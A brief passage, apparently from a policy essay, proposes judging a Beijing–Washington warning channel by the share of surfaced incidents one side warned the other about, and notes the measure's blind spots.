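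The channel would be working fairly well if Beijing or Washington had warned the other about eight out of ten such incidents that came to light, but it would be mostly symbolic if they had warned about only one. This measure would miss incidents that both a company and its government managed to hide, and it can't be calculated until the two governments agree on what to report.
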